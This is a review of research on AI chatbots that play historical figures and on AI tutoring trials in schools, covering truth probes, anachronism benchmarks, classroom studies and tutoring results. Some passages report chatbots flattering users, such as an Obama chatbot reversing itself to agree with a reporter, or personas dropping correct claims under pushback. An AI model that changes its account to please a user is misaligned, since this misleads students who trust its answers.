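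The researcher persona's answers were argued in more depth than the default version's. The answer on Alexander separated the scale of his achievements from moral judgement of them. The answer on Brexit distinguished arguments about values from arguments about facts and pointed out weaknesses in both sides' reasoning. The persona's answers were also about 70% longer, which left more room for such points. However, they followed the textbook somewhat less closely, and an 11-year-old might have learned more from the shorter answers.

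The serious error was in NotebookLM's answer about Stalin, which gave 1792 as the year he began to move away from the New Economic Policy, the limited market economy of the 1920s. The correct year was 1927, which has the same four digits, and Stalin wasn't born until 1878. The rest of the account moved coherently from the old policy to full planning and then to its consequences. Werner calls this a hinge-fact failure, in which one wrong date, name or number undermines an otherwise coherent account.

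Many students would notice that 1792 is absurd, but a slip to 1937 would be much harder to catch because the story would still seem to fit the century. The connection to a textbook makes this worse, since students have good reason to trust an answer that appears to come from their assigned book.

Werner collected only one answer per question from each set-up, 20 in all, and was the only person to assess them. NotebookLM might have given the right date on a second try, and the other set-ups might have made similar mistakes. He presents the error as an example of how such answers can fail and doesn't use it to rank the systems. The persona was also a modern researcher, so its better arguments give little reason to expect better arguments from a simulated Alexander.

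### What a model treats as true while in character

Playing a historical figure, unlike playing an expert, requires a model to assert things that conflict with most of its training. Sturgeon and colleagues studied whether the model then starts to treat those things as true. Their 15 historical personas were ten named figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five types of people, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 claims that people believed in that era and 120 claims on similar topics that were false both then and now.

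To look inside the models, the researchers used truth probes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers ran 800 true and 800 false statements through a model and recorded the numbers a₁, a₂, … at one layer. They then found weights that separated the two groups:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The weights w and the constant b make the score high for true statements and low for false ones. The researchers could then use the same formula to score new statements. They rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. If playing Darwin changed what the model treated as true, the score for the claim about the aether should have moved towards 1.

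Statements' scores hardly changed when the persona came from a prompt, examples or training on dialogue. A model prompted to play Darwin would assert his beliefs, but those beliefs scored close to comparable falsehoods that he would have rejected. The persona had a small selective effect, lowering the scores of most statements but lowering those of claims believed in the character's era the least. After training on dialogue, claims believed in that era scored 0.43 on Llama 3.3 70B, up by only 0.05, while claims true both then and now scored 0.86.

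The researchers also tested how firmly the models held to these claims. They put an era-believed claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the reply defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Llama 3.3 70B's results were:

| | After training on dialogue | After character training |
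|---|---|---|
| Defends era-believed claims | 14% | 62% |
| Defends falsehoods the figure would have rejected | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Reasons from era-believed claims | 35% | 70% |
| Rise in the probe score of era-believed claims | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, defended claims that people believed in the character's era 17% of the time after training on dialogue and 42% after character training. When given only a prompt or examples, the models defended such claims less often than after training on dialogue.

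A student could easily type "Are you sure?", and a Darwin persona created only by a prompt would then usually withdraw its claim that the aether exists, often while still speaking as Darwin. This would give the student a false picture of Victorian science, in which a naturalist abandons the standard physics of his day because of a vague remark about experts. The persona could also abandon correct claims. After training on dialogue, Llama 3.3 70B defended claims that were true both then and now only 65% of the time.

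Character training makes the portrayal more stable, but the model may then confidently defend the aether to a student who correctly objects that it doesn't exist. Llama 3.3 70B also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after character training. That suits a figure in 1882, but it would be a serious fault in a model that also had to step out of the role and explain current science. For a school, a persona that gives up false beliefs easily may be the safer choice, provided that the teacher explains what people believed at the time.

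These percentages come from an artificial test. The models defended sentences the researchers had supplied, and they faced one fixed challenge instead of a student's argument. Language models also wrote and checked the lists of claims people believed in each era, so a historian might disagree about what some of the figures believed.

The probe results need even more caution, because the probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. One sign of this is that era-believed claims must have scored nearly 0.4 before training on dialogue, well above the average false statement, perhaps because old scientific theories sound more reasonable than ordinary falsehoods. The order of the training methods also depends on the measure. On the probe's original scale, the gap between era-believed claims and comparable falsehoods widened more after training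 on dialogue (0.93) than after character training (0.56), the reverse of the order in the table.

Some evidence suggests that the probes measure something relevant. After training on dialogue, models defended about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones. But Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored single statements, and representations can shift over a longer exchange. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes affected the topics under discussion but mostly not general knowledge. A long conversation with a simulated Darwin could therefore affect the model more than the probe scores suggest.

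### Knowing only what the figure could have known

Anachronisms are easier to test than beliefs, because researchers can ask about events after the character's time. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this with characters from four series of novels, such as Harry Potter in his first year at school. GPT-4o responded correctly to only 46% of questions about the character's future, even though its prompt told it not to mention later events. In one of the paper's examples, a teenage Harry talks about his future wife.

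A separate checking step raised GPT-4o's score on questions about the character's future to 94.5%. Before each reply, the model worked out whether the question concerned the character's past or future and then received a reminder. However, its score on past events the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%. Retrieval that could fetch passages from later in the story lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on questions about the future from 46.5% to 33.5%. A school that connects a simulated Lincoln to a full biography could cause the same problem, because the book also covers his assassination and its aftermath.

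Knowledge of later events can also affect a model's answer without appearing in it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes telling models to answer as if their knowledge stopped in 2018 and asking them which year the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that the pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. Three older models correctly changed their answers on about 82.5% of direct questions about later facts but on only 19.2% of indirect questions like this one. Models trained to reason did better on the indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on about 70% and OpenAI's o3 on about 50%.

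A history teacher could easily miss this kind of error. A simulated banker in early 1929 might predict a long depression without mentioning the crash that came in October. The answer would contain no anachronism a student could point to, but it would make the depression look much more predictable than it was. Asking what people expected is a good way to teach history, so these questions are likely to come up.

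Better instructions also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first state their cutoff date and then recall a dated fact relevant to the question. They asked whether each of 900 events from the 13th to the 21st century had ever occurred, with a cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% with the two added steps. It had correctly dated every event beforehand, so its errors came from using knowledge it should have set aside.

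The same steps raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers on indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it only to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later events. These percentages depend heavily on which questions are used. With the same plain instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of indirect questions in the earlier study and 57% in this one, which kept only questions that all the models could normally answer.

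Another weakness of the test with 900 events is that the right answer was "no" whenever a cutoff applied, so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. To be useful, a model playing Darwin has to remember the Crimean War as well as forget the First World War, but this test only checks whether it forgets later events.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both with much newer models in *Chronologic*. They wrote 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and asked models to answer as a particular kind of writer at a particular date. Some questions had no answer at the time. For example, a radio engineer writing in 1924 can't explain the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which didn't exist until the 1940s, so the model should reply "insufficient information".

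GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on the 234 questions testing knowledge and reasoning, 62 of which had no answer at the time. Even if all its errors were on those 62, it would have got roughly 85% of them right. This is a large improvement on the older results, but the instructions told models to say when the information wasn't available. A persona told to stay lively and in character might do worse.

Writing like someone from the period was harder. GPT-5.6 did best on these tasks, scoring 71.7 on a scale where genuine period passages averaged about 90. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26. The new models are good at matching the language of a given date but tend to exaggerate. They put "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and make female characters too pious. A student could mistake that piety for evidence of how Victorian women thought.

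The position of the writer being simulated matters as well as the date. One question was how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. An Indian nationalist historian in 1922 stressed that Indians had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay wrote his minute on education, while a colonial report of 1882 gave Macaulay most of the credit. When the researchers deliberately gave GPT-5.4 the wrong writer and date for each question, its score on writing tasks fell from 68 to 54. A prompt that says only "a person in India in the 1920s" doesn't specify which side the model should take.

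Underwood and colleagues tested types of writer and avoided well-known authors, so their results don't show how often a simulated Darwin invents a letter or a friendship. Famous figures may be easier for a model to play because so much has been written about them, but students can also ask about their private lives in much more detail.

Another approach is to train a model only on old text, to keep out knowledge of later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest such models, trained only on text from before 1930. Talkie scored 23% on *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions and 33 on its writing tasks, far behind the best general models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that later knowledge still leaked into a model trained on older text, partly through metadata, and warns that modern social values may have leaked in too.

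Modern values in a simulated historical figure are harder for students to spot than references to later inventions. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that ordinary models copy nineteenth-century diction but keep modern scientific, political and ethical assumptions, and that they inevitably import later knowledge. The *Chronologic* results suggest that "inevitably" is too strong for facts, since new models usually recognise what a writer couldn't have known. The claim is more convincing for attitudes, and a student would need to know the period well to notice that a character's attitudes are too modern.

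How much an error matters also depends on what the student thinks the character is. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper on chatbots in museums, discusses a chatbot that plays Pelle, a poor nineteenth-century Danish worker from a novel. Visitors would probably forgive Pelle for saying he loved sushi more easily than they would forgive the same mistake from a chatbot speaking for the museum. A simulated Darwin falls between these two cases because it invents the words of a real person, and a student may well quote them in an essay.

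## Students talking to simulated historical figures

Teachers began letting students interview simulated historical figures soon after ChatGPT appeared, but little research has examined what students learn from these interviews. The systematic review *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in History Education* covers 18 studies, most of them qualitative or mixed-method, across all uses of AI in history teaching. Two recent studies followed middle-school students, aged roughly 11 to 14, who questioned simulated figures in class.

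### Five figures in five lessons

*Conversations for Learning* (Shanghvi, Thakare and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in India with chatbots simulating Mahatma Gandhi, Albert Einstein, Benjamin Franklin, Leonardo da Vinci and Chanakya, an adviser to the first Maurya emperor. At an English-medium city school, 52 volunteers from grades 6 to 8 talked to a different figure in each of five sessions. They received reading material a week earlier and had five minutes to review it before starting. Each student worked alone on a device and could ask anything.

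To set up retrieval for the chatbots, the researchers cut a collection of documents into short passages, and software turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a student asked a question, the software converted it in the same way and found the passages with the most similar numbers. It gave these to a ChatGPT model, which also had instructions on how the figure should speak. A student who asked the Gandhi chatbot why he chose to fight for freedom might get a reply based on passages about South Africa and nonviolence.

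The system logged all the conversations, but the published analysis follows only one student, and the researchers don't explain how they chose that student. They conclude that the student's questions progressed from factual to reflective, ethical and hypothetical, but the questions they print only weakly support this. The student was already asking Gandhi a hypothetical question on the first day ("What if you didn't face challenges in Africa?") and on the last day asked Chanakya "Why are you famous?" and how to score well in every subject. The questions may have progressed somewhat within each session, but that could be because most people start an interview with easy questions.

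The study didn't measure learning. Shanghvi and colleagues call the replies historically accurate but don't report checking them, and some needed checking. The Franklin chatbot combined "An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure", which Franklin did write, with "When we share knowledge, we uplift each other", which sounds like a modern motivational slogan. The paper gives no source for either line, and a 12-year-old couldn't tell which one is safe to quote in an essay. The simulated Chanakya, based on a man who lived in the fourth century BC, listed poor communication among the weaknesses of leaders and gave tips on organising study time.

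The student also asked the simulated Franklin about his views on slavery. The paper doesn't include the reply, although this was probably the question where accuracy mattered most. Franklin owned slaves for much of his life and later became president of an abolition society, so a chatbot could easily give a true answer that left out one of these facts.

### A Hammurabi that students programmed

Gomes, Junco and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots to Support Disciplinary Literacy in Social Studies for Middle School*, studied a much more structured assignment. The 41 students were in grades 6 and 7 at a school in northern Illinois and took most of their subjects in Spanish. The sixth graders questioned Hammurabi, the Babylonian king known for his code of laws, before they studied him. The seventh graders chose figures such as George Washington and Thomas Jefferson after a unit on the founding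 of the United States. Students had to:

1. research the figure and fill in a planning sheet about his life, times, beliefs and legacy
2. write at least five questions, with help from models and sentence starters
3. enter the planning sheet into MagicSchool, an AI platform for schools, which turned it into a chatbot
4. ask at least three of the questions, record the replies and consider which sources might confirm or contradict them
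5. write a reflection on the figure, the replies and what the activity showed about historians' work and AI.

Some students doubted what they read. One said Washington was supposed to speak only English and asked the teacher how a Spanish-speaking version could really be him. Another didn't remember learning about something the Hammurabi chatbot claimed to have done and asked whether Hammurabi had really done it. Like the adults in Li and colleagues' statistics study, these students became suspicious when a reply conflicted with what they already knew. At other times students treated the chatbot as an authority, and Gomes and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge affected how well students could judge it. This is a problem for the sixth-grade version of the lesson, where students could check the replies only against their own quick research.

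Letting students write the character is also somewhat circular. One planning sheet gave Hammurabi "a ruthless, brave, and determined personality", and one student wrote in a reflection about learning that he was very harsh with his laws. The sheet and the reflection may have come from different students, but a student could easily put a claim into the chatbot, get it back in Hammurabi's voice and take that as confirmation. The teacher told students that the replies would reflect what they had entered, but this is only partly true. The model also adds material from its training, which may be the source of the unfamiliar claim about Hammurabi.

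Gomes and colleagues write that the assignment appeared to make it easier for these students to take part. That is plausible, but the study can't show that the chatbot was the reason. The students worked in their strongest language with a lot of support, and a Spanish text with the same sentence starters might have helped just as much. Several of the best questions, such as what was happening in Babylon that inspired the code of laws, followed models in the assignment. The first author also designed the lessons, taught them and helped analyse the results. The researchers acknowledge these limits and claim no growth or long-term effect.

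### Whether the character holds students' interest

The most common argument for simulated figures is that students enjoy them. For *Can AI Make History Class More Fun for Students?*, Klein (2025) interviewed Heather Brown, an Illinois elementary school teacher who was bored by history as a child. Brown uses MagicSchool figures in a project where students research a historical person and then dress up as them. One student in the Illinois study enjoyed the conversation with Hammurabi "as if I were actually talking to him", but recognised that it wasn't really him. Other reflections were brief, and Gomes and colleagues describe engagement as uneven.

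The most detailed account of how students behave with such a chatbot concerns a fictional character. *How a Holden Caulfield Chatbot Helped My Students Develop AI Literacy* (Kentz, 2024) describes a class that spent more than two months on *The Catcher in the Rye* and then interviewed its narrator on Character.AI, a site where users create characters. Some students confided in Holden about family and school. Others completed the task while treating him as just a program, fired off questions as if he were a search engine, or taunted him for fun.

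One student became frightened and shut his computer when the chatbot playing Holden seemed to break down and cry alone. Kentz reminded him that everything the chatbot wrote was made up and let him continue. The chatbot then began to speak as J.D. Salinger, the book's author, and gave such predictable answers about the novel that the student eventually got bored. The class would have looked very engaged to a teacher, but much of that engagement had little to do with understanding the book.

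The length of a conversation is also a poor measure of curiosity. The chatbots in the Indian study ended their replies with encouragement or a question, which Shanghvi and colleagues say kept the student asking questions. Without such help, many students may not know what to ask. Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, quotes Khan Academy's Kristen DiCerbo as saying that "Students aren't great at asking questions well". He thinks the problem is more likely that the chatbots aren't good at inviting or answering questions.

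John Warner, who taught writing for more than 20 years, doubts that there is any good evidence that simulated historical figures engage students. In *AI Tutors*, his debate with John Bailey, he complains that Sal Khan's 2024 book on AI in education only speculates about how interesting it must be when a simulated Rembrandt asks whether you like to paint. Warner cites a Gallup survey in which 60% of students said they had been excited to learn because they wanted to know more about the topic, and the same share said it was because the teacher made it exciting. Only 23% chose lessons that used technology. However, the survey didn't ask about simulated figures, and 46% chose hands-on activities such as experiments and simulations, which an interview with Rembrandt might resemble. Bailey, who defends AI tutors, argues that critics underestimate how fast the models are improving. This is a good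 answer to complaints about accuracy, but a better model won't necessarily interest a student for longer.

Neither of the classroom studies had a comparison group. A good test would compare three groups: students who question a simulated figure, students who question an ordinary chatbot with the same sources, and students who read those sources. The ordinary chatbot is needed to separate the effect of the persona from other effects of using AI. In Karell and colleagues' experiments, adults remembered more from AI summaries than from Wikipedia, even though the summaries had no persona. If students did better with a simulated Lincoln than with a textbook, the reason might likewise be something else, such as shorter sentences. The test would also need to run for several weeks, since some of the students' interest probably comes from novelty.

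Discussion between students could matter more than the simulated figure. Shanghvi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dimitra Petousi and colleagues in which a chatbot prompted groups of high-school students to talk to each other about the past. The chatbot was meant to start a discussion rather than supply information, and it reportedly encouraged historical empathy.

### Obama, Anne Frank and apologetic Nazis

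Journalists and historians have tested simulated figures more critically than the classroom studies did. In 2023, Education Week asked a reporter who had covered Barack Obama's whole presidency to question an Obama chatbot about his education policies, including with some trick questions.

| Topic | The chatbot's answer | What Obama said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the Top, his grant programme for schools | He had been too hands-off, and then, one answer later, he had gone too far | He had made neither criticism |
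| The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 | He opposed it and signed it with disappointment | He supported it and called it a "Christmas miracle" |
| Judging teachers partly by test scores | It was a bad idea, and he didn't know that he had ever supported it | His administration pushed states to do it |
| Vouchers for private schools | He opposed them | He did oppose them |

In six of the 12 answers, the chatbot repeated other people's criticisms of Obama's policies or of American schools. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Education Week that a model without enough information about a person's own views may draw on what others said, which in this case meant Obama's critics. The chatbot may also have been agreeing with the reporter, since it switched from "too hands-off" to "I went too far" immediately after the reporter objected that people had accused Obama of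 being too rigid.

This was one conversation with a 2023 chatbot, and current models would very likely get the facts about the 2015 law right. They may still confuse a person's views with what others wrote about them, especially if the person left few words of their own. Students would find this error hard to detect because the criticisms are real but attributed to the wrong person.

Simulated Holocaust victims have caused much more anger. Futurism reported that the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann had tried SchoolAI's Anne Frank chatbot and found that it avoided blaming the Nazis for her death and steered the conversation towards something positive. SchoolAI explained in *Strengthening Ethical AI in Classrooms* that it had prompted the chatbot to keep replies short, stay in character and focus on a particular lesson's theme. Questions such as "Who killed you?" therefore got replies that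 left out the Nazis' role in the Holocaust.

The explanation is plausible, although the company has an obvious interest in blaming a prompt that it can easily rewrite. Anne Frank died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp, most likely of typhus, and her diary ends three days before her arrest, so nothing she wrote could answer the question. A truthful reply has to explain why the Nazis were responsible for a death from disease. That is difficult in a sentence or two, and a girl who is still in hiding could not know about her own death. The chatbot could answer properly only by breaking character, which its instructions prohibited.

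The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* described Historical Figures Chat, an app that claimed to simulate 20,000 people. Its simulations of Nazis who had never repented apologised for the Holocaust. A student could conclude that the people responsible came to regret what they did. Developers train models to be polite and to condemn atrocities, so a simulated Nazi may well apologise. But a chatbot that expressed a Nazi's actual views convincingly would be writing new antisemitic propaganda for students. Since neither version is acceptable, there is a good case for not simulating perpetrators and using teacher-selected documents instead.

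Users can be enthusiastic about a simulation that is inaccurate. beSpacific's *How TikTok Is Distorting the Memory of the Holocaust* describes a popular AI-generated video in which Anne Frank claims that the Nazis murdered her in Auschwitz, the wrong camp. One viewer wrote "Learned more in five minutes than in five years of school". Because this was a video, thousands of people could see the mistake and someone could correct it publicly, whereas only one student may see a mistake that a chatbot makes in a private conversation.

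### Tighter control and duller characters

Simulated historical figures can be restricted to approved sources to try to make them more reliable. *If These Walls Could Talk*, the 2026 paper on museum chatbots, describes two attempts to do this in Denmark, which made the characters much less interesting.

The National Gallery of Denmark used retrieval to limit a chatbot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen to material the museum had selected. The chatbot then couldn't answer most of the questions visitors were likely to ask, such as what she loved or hated. An art critic called its answers "polite and profoundly bland". The museum printed cards with questions the chatbot could answer, but according to *If These Walls Could Talk*, choosing from them felt like browsing a list of frequently asked questions.

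At the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, the designer Maria Padilla Engstrøm used a chatbot to give a voice to a mannequin of a nineteenth-century worker on strike. She tried several prompts that told the model to use only the museum's sources and not to make anything up. Visitors and staff liked the chatbot better the less she restricted it. When people asked about the worker's favourite dish and his pets, the chatbot told them to ask about something within his "area of interest". The model also often failed to follow the restrictions.

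Engstrøm had more success when she turned the worker into Pelle, a character from a novel. Visitors particularly valued hearing one person's story, and the chatbot can invent a favourite dish for Pelle without attributing it to a real person. A history teacher could do the same with an invented mill worker or soldier. The paper also suggests adding characters with opposing views, such as a factory owner who thinks the strikers' demands are unreasonable. That could help students see that a single account is incomplete, which is harder when they talk to only one famous person.

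*If These Walls Could Talk* calls the conflict between reliability and lively conversation a fundamental dilemma. The evidence for this comes from a few prototypes and one exhibition. Badly written refusals may be part of the problem. When Brown asked a MagicSchool chatbot playing Agatha Christie for her favourite Marvel film, it explained that the films came after Christie's lifetime and offered to talk about her books and travels. The striking worker could similarly have said that nobody recorded his favourite dish and then described what families like his usually ate. That answer would be accurate and would show students where the historical record stops. These studies did not test whether students would find it interesting.

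### Speaking for the dead

Advocates and critics also disagree about whether simulated figures lead students towards historical sources or away from them. Young (2024), in *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?*, interviewed Lynn Rogoff, who made an animated film about Sacagawea, the Shoshone woman who helped guide the Lewis and Clark expedition across North America. Viewers can question an AI version of her. Rogoff says the explorers' journals are not easy to read and hopes the character will interest students enough to try them. Jared Ten Brink, a doctoral student in education and a member of the Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi, wants high-school students to read the journals themselves, without "the filter of a chatbot".

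Researchers could settle part of this by recording whether students read more or less of the journals after talking to the character. But Sacagawea is an especially difficult case because she left no writings. Historians know about her largely from the journals of the men she travelled with, so a chatbot that speaks as her has to invent her side of the story. Developers have much more to work with when a figure wrote a great deal. Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025) describes a project at Lingnan University in Hong Kong in which university students questioned simulations of figures such as the writer Lu Xun and the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen. The answers were based on the figures' own writings and other documents. The model still writes new sentences, though, so a student needs to see the original passage to know how close they are to it.

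Supporters also hope that conversations will help students see events from another person's point of view. Some questions in the Illinois study did this well, such as when students asked Hammurabi how he would answer the many people who disagreed with his laws. To ask that, a student has to recognise that the laws were controversial and that Hammurabi would have had a defence. The reply is much less valuable as evidence because it is a model's guess about what a Babylonian king would say. A teacher could get much of the benefit by having students write the reply themselves from Hammurabi's code and other sources.

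Warner rejects these chatbots entirely in his 2024 post "Just say no to historical figure chatbots: Against digital necromancy", cited in Educators Technology's *AI Chatbots in the History Classroom* (2025). He objects that they invent speech and soften people's views, and that it is wrong to turn a real person into a talking program. Students already have the person's own words and the work of historians. *Poor facsimile* describes a similar reaction after The Washington Post published an interview with a simulation of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and led others to freedom. Critics found it in poor taste, particularly given the many good books about her.

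Better models would weaken the objection about accuracy but not the moral one, since even a perfect imitation of Tubman would say things in her name that she never chose to say. Novelists, film-makers and actors have always done this too, but a novelist decides on every line and can defend it, while nobody reads a chatbot's sentences before the student does. An actor playing Jefferson can also notice that a child has misunderstood and step out of the role to explain.

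Opinions differ even about AI depictions of Holocaust victims. In 2025 the Auschwitz-Birkenau memorial museum condemned AI-generated images of victims as disrespectful. But when the World Jewish Congress released a short AI-generated clip of Anne Frank that June, a survivor's daughter was among those who praised it, according to JTA's *Experts debate whether AI-generated Holocaust content aids memory or distorts it*. Still, a silent clip of a girl writing goes much less far than a chatbot that answers in her name. The moral objection seems strongest for victims of recent atrocities, whose relatives may still be alive, and weaker for someone like Hammurabi.

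Micah Miner, who directs instructional technology for a school district near Chicago, told Education Week (2023) that a James Madison chatbot could give very different answers about the Constitution depending on whether a Democrat or a Republican had programmed it. Students normally can't see the system prompt, so they would struggle to detect this. Letting them write the character, as in Illinois, at least shows them that somebody has to choose the character's views. Miner advised against using such chatbots in social studies but made an exception for lessons about how AI works.

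### Checking the figure against sources

Some teachers have students check the claims in a simulated figure's replies. Students have to do much more for this than read a general warning, such as Character.AI's "Remember: Everything characters say is made up!" Common Sense Media called the replies of Khanmigo's historical figures "speculations at best" and thought they could influence how young students saw these people, despite frequent reminders that the conversation was a simulation.

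In the Holden project, students wrote an essay on whether the chatbot had improved their understanding of the character. Edutopia's *Using Character Chatbots in English Class* describes how they could pair evidence from the chat with evidence from the book. In their essays, students found the chatbot useless when it repeated the book. If it added something new, they felt that someone other than the real Holden was lying to them. Only a few moments seemed both believable and new.

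An advantage of simulating real people is that a new claim about them may be true, and students may be able to confirm it in another source. A student who learns from a simulated Agatha Christie that she worked in a pharmacy during the First World War can look this up in a biography. But claims about private feelings and ordinary days, which make a character feel alive, are often impossible to check. Students need to learn to mark such claims as unsupported, even when they can't show that the claims are false.

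The other difficulty is time. Educators Technology suggests short routines, such as checking three claims or holding a five-minute interview and verifying one thing from it. These fit into a lesson but will miss most isolated errors. If a conversation contains 20 factual claims and one is false, checking three at random will catch the false one only 15% of the time. Students would do better to check the dates, names and quotations they plan to use in their work, since errors there would do the most damage.

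There is little evidence on how well students carry out such checks. *Exploring History Through AI*, a school's report on its own fifth-grade class, states that students learned to check a chatbot's answers against primary sources, but doesn't report how many errors the chatbot made or how many the students found. The K20 Center at the University of Oklahoma recommends a similar activity, in which students test their knowledge of a figure by critiquing what a chatbot says.

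The teacher who ran the Holden project later wrote in an online discussion that some students believed the chatbot even when it said something stupid, and that others knew the material but lacked the skill to compare it with the replies. He still considers the exercise useful, because a teacher can see from the transcripts which students have not understood the topic. That is reasonable if the teacher reads them and corrects the mistakes. Otherwise, the students who know least are likely to leave with new false beliefs.

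He also noticed that the class that did the project came to think Character.AI was dumb, while his other class was hooked on it. This is one teacher's impression of two classes that may have differed from the start, but it fits the views of Miner and Education Week's reporter, who both found these chatbots more useful for teaching about AI than for teaching the subject. Warner replied in the same discussion that teachers could already assess students' understanding without a chatbot. For history alone, he is probably right, since students can practise the same comparison on two conflicting letters, both of which are real evidence.

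The timing of the exercise also matters. The Illinois seventh graders talked to the simulated Washington and Jefferson after studying them, and the Holden class had finished the book, so these students could check the replies against what they had learned. Students who know less can still compare transcripts. In a class discussion, Kentz's students realised that the same chatbot had reacted to each of them differently. If five students ask Lincoln the same question and get two incompatible answers, they know without looking anything up that at least one is wrong. Five matching answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake to everyone.

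## Randomised trials in schools: what students learned

The classroom studies of simulated historical figures had no comparison groups, so they can't show whether the conversations taught students anything. Randomised trials can, but the large ones so far have tested tutors for mathematics and programming. Most experiments have been small and short. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning performance from a recent meta-analysis. Only 13 lasted more than eight weeks, and a typical group had about 36 students.

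The larger trials also differ in what they compare. Some compare a tutor with no tutor, while others compare a teacher who has AI help with the same teacher working alone. In one, every student uses the same chatbot and only the order of the exercises changes. A good result in one trial may therefore not apply to the product a school is considering buying.

### Practice with GPT-4, then a test without it

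In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with a high school in Turkey, which they reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part across about 50 classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, students practised mathematics they had already covered in class and then took a test without help.

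Every student could use notes and a textbook during practice. One group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these results relative to students with no chatbot:

| Chatbot during practice | Practice score | Score on the test without help |
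|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These are relative changes, so a 17% drop would lower a score of 50 to 41.5. Practice scores were a very poor guide to learning here. The GPT Tutor group more than doubled its practice score but learned about as much as students who had only a textbook.

The researchers also checked GPT-4's answers to the practice problems and found that the GPT Base version was correct only about half the time. Its errors were mostly in reasoning and less often in arithmetic. GPT Tutor had less opportunity to make mistakes because its instructions included the solutions.

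Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". That is plausible, but the two chatbots differed in how readily they gave answers and whether they had the solutions, so the trial can't fully separate the harm from copying from the harm from wrong explanations. Current models would solve nearly all of these problems, which should remove most of the wrong explanations but would also make copying more rewarding.

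### Teachers with and without AI drafts

In May and June 2025, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, tested a much more tightly controlled tutor. Their report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), covers 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Both organisations had an interest in a good result.

Eedi's questions have four options, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform stepped in:

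- 91 students always received a written hint about the misconception behind their answer.
- The other 74 were connected to a chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a qualified teacher wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM.

In a supervised chat, LearnLM drafted each message, and the teacher approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything. The platform then measured three outcomes, adjusted here for students' performance before the trial.

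| Outcome | Written hint | Teacher alone | LearnLM with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two percentages are less impressive than they look, because students had several chances to answer and few options to choose from. A student who avoided the first wrong option and then guessed would get the second try right 33% of the time. A student who guessed every answer would get at least one later question right 67% of the time.

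Both kinds of chat still clearly beat the hints on these two outcomes. The measured gap may be slightly too large, because students could cancel a chat before the first message arrived. When they did, the platform showed them a hint instead, and the researchers counted the case as a hint. Students who cancel are probably less willing to work on their mistake, which would lower the average for hints.

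The most widely quoted result is the 5.5-point advantage of supervised LearnLM over teachers alone on the next topic, or about 18 more right answers in 328 cases. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the data and the assumptions of the analysis. The researchers estimate a 93.6% chance that the advantage is real. The result is promising, but the report's description of it as "a clear advantage" is too strong.

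The interval may also be too narrow, because the 74 students had 971 chats, or about 13 each, and results from the same student tend to be similar. The researchers adjusted for each student's earlier performance but describe no further correction for this similarity. Some teachers also said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the trial would have underestimated the difference.

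The question on the next topic comes closer to testing transfer than a second try at the same question. But the next topic built directly on the last one. The researchers also counted only students who reached it on the same day, so the trial can't show what students remembered a week later. Later exam results couldn't have separated the effects of the two kinds of chat, because each student in the chat group had both.

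### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts during the trial, and the report counts five factual errors among them, or 0.14%. The five errors were:

- giving the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, when it is 3
- inserting the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English message
- asking for three numbers when there were two
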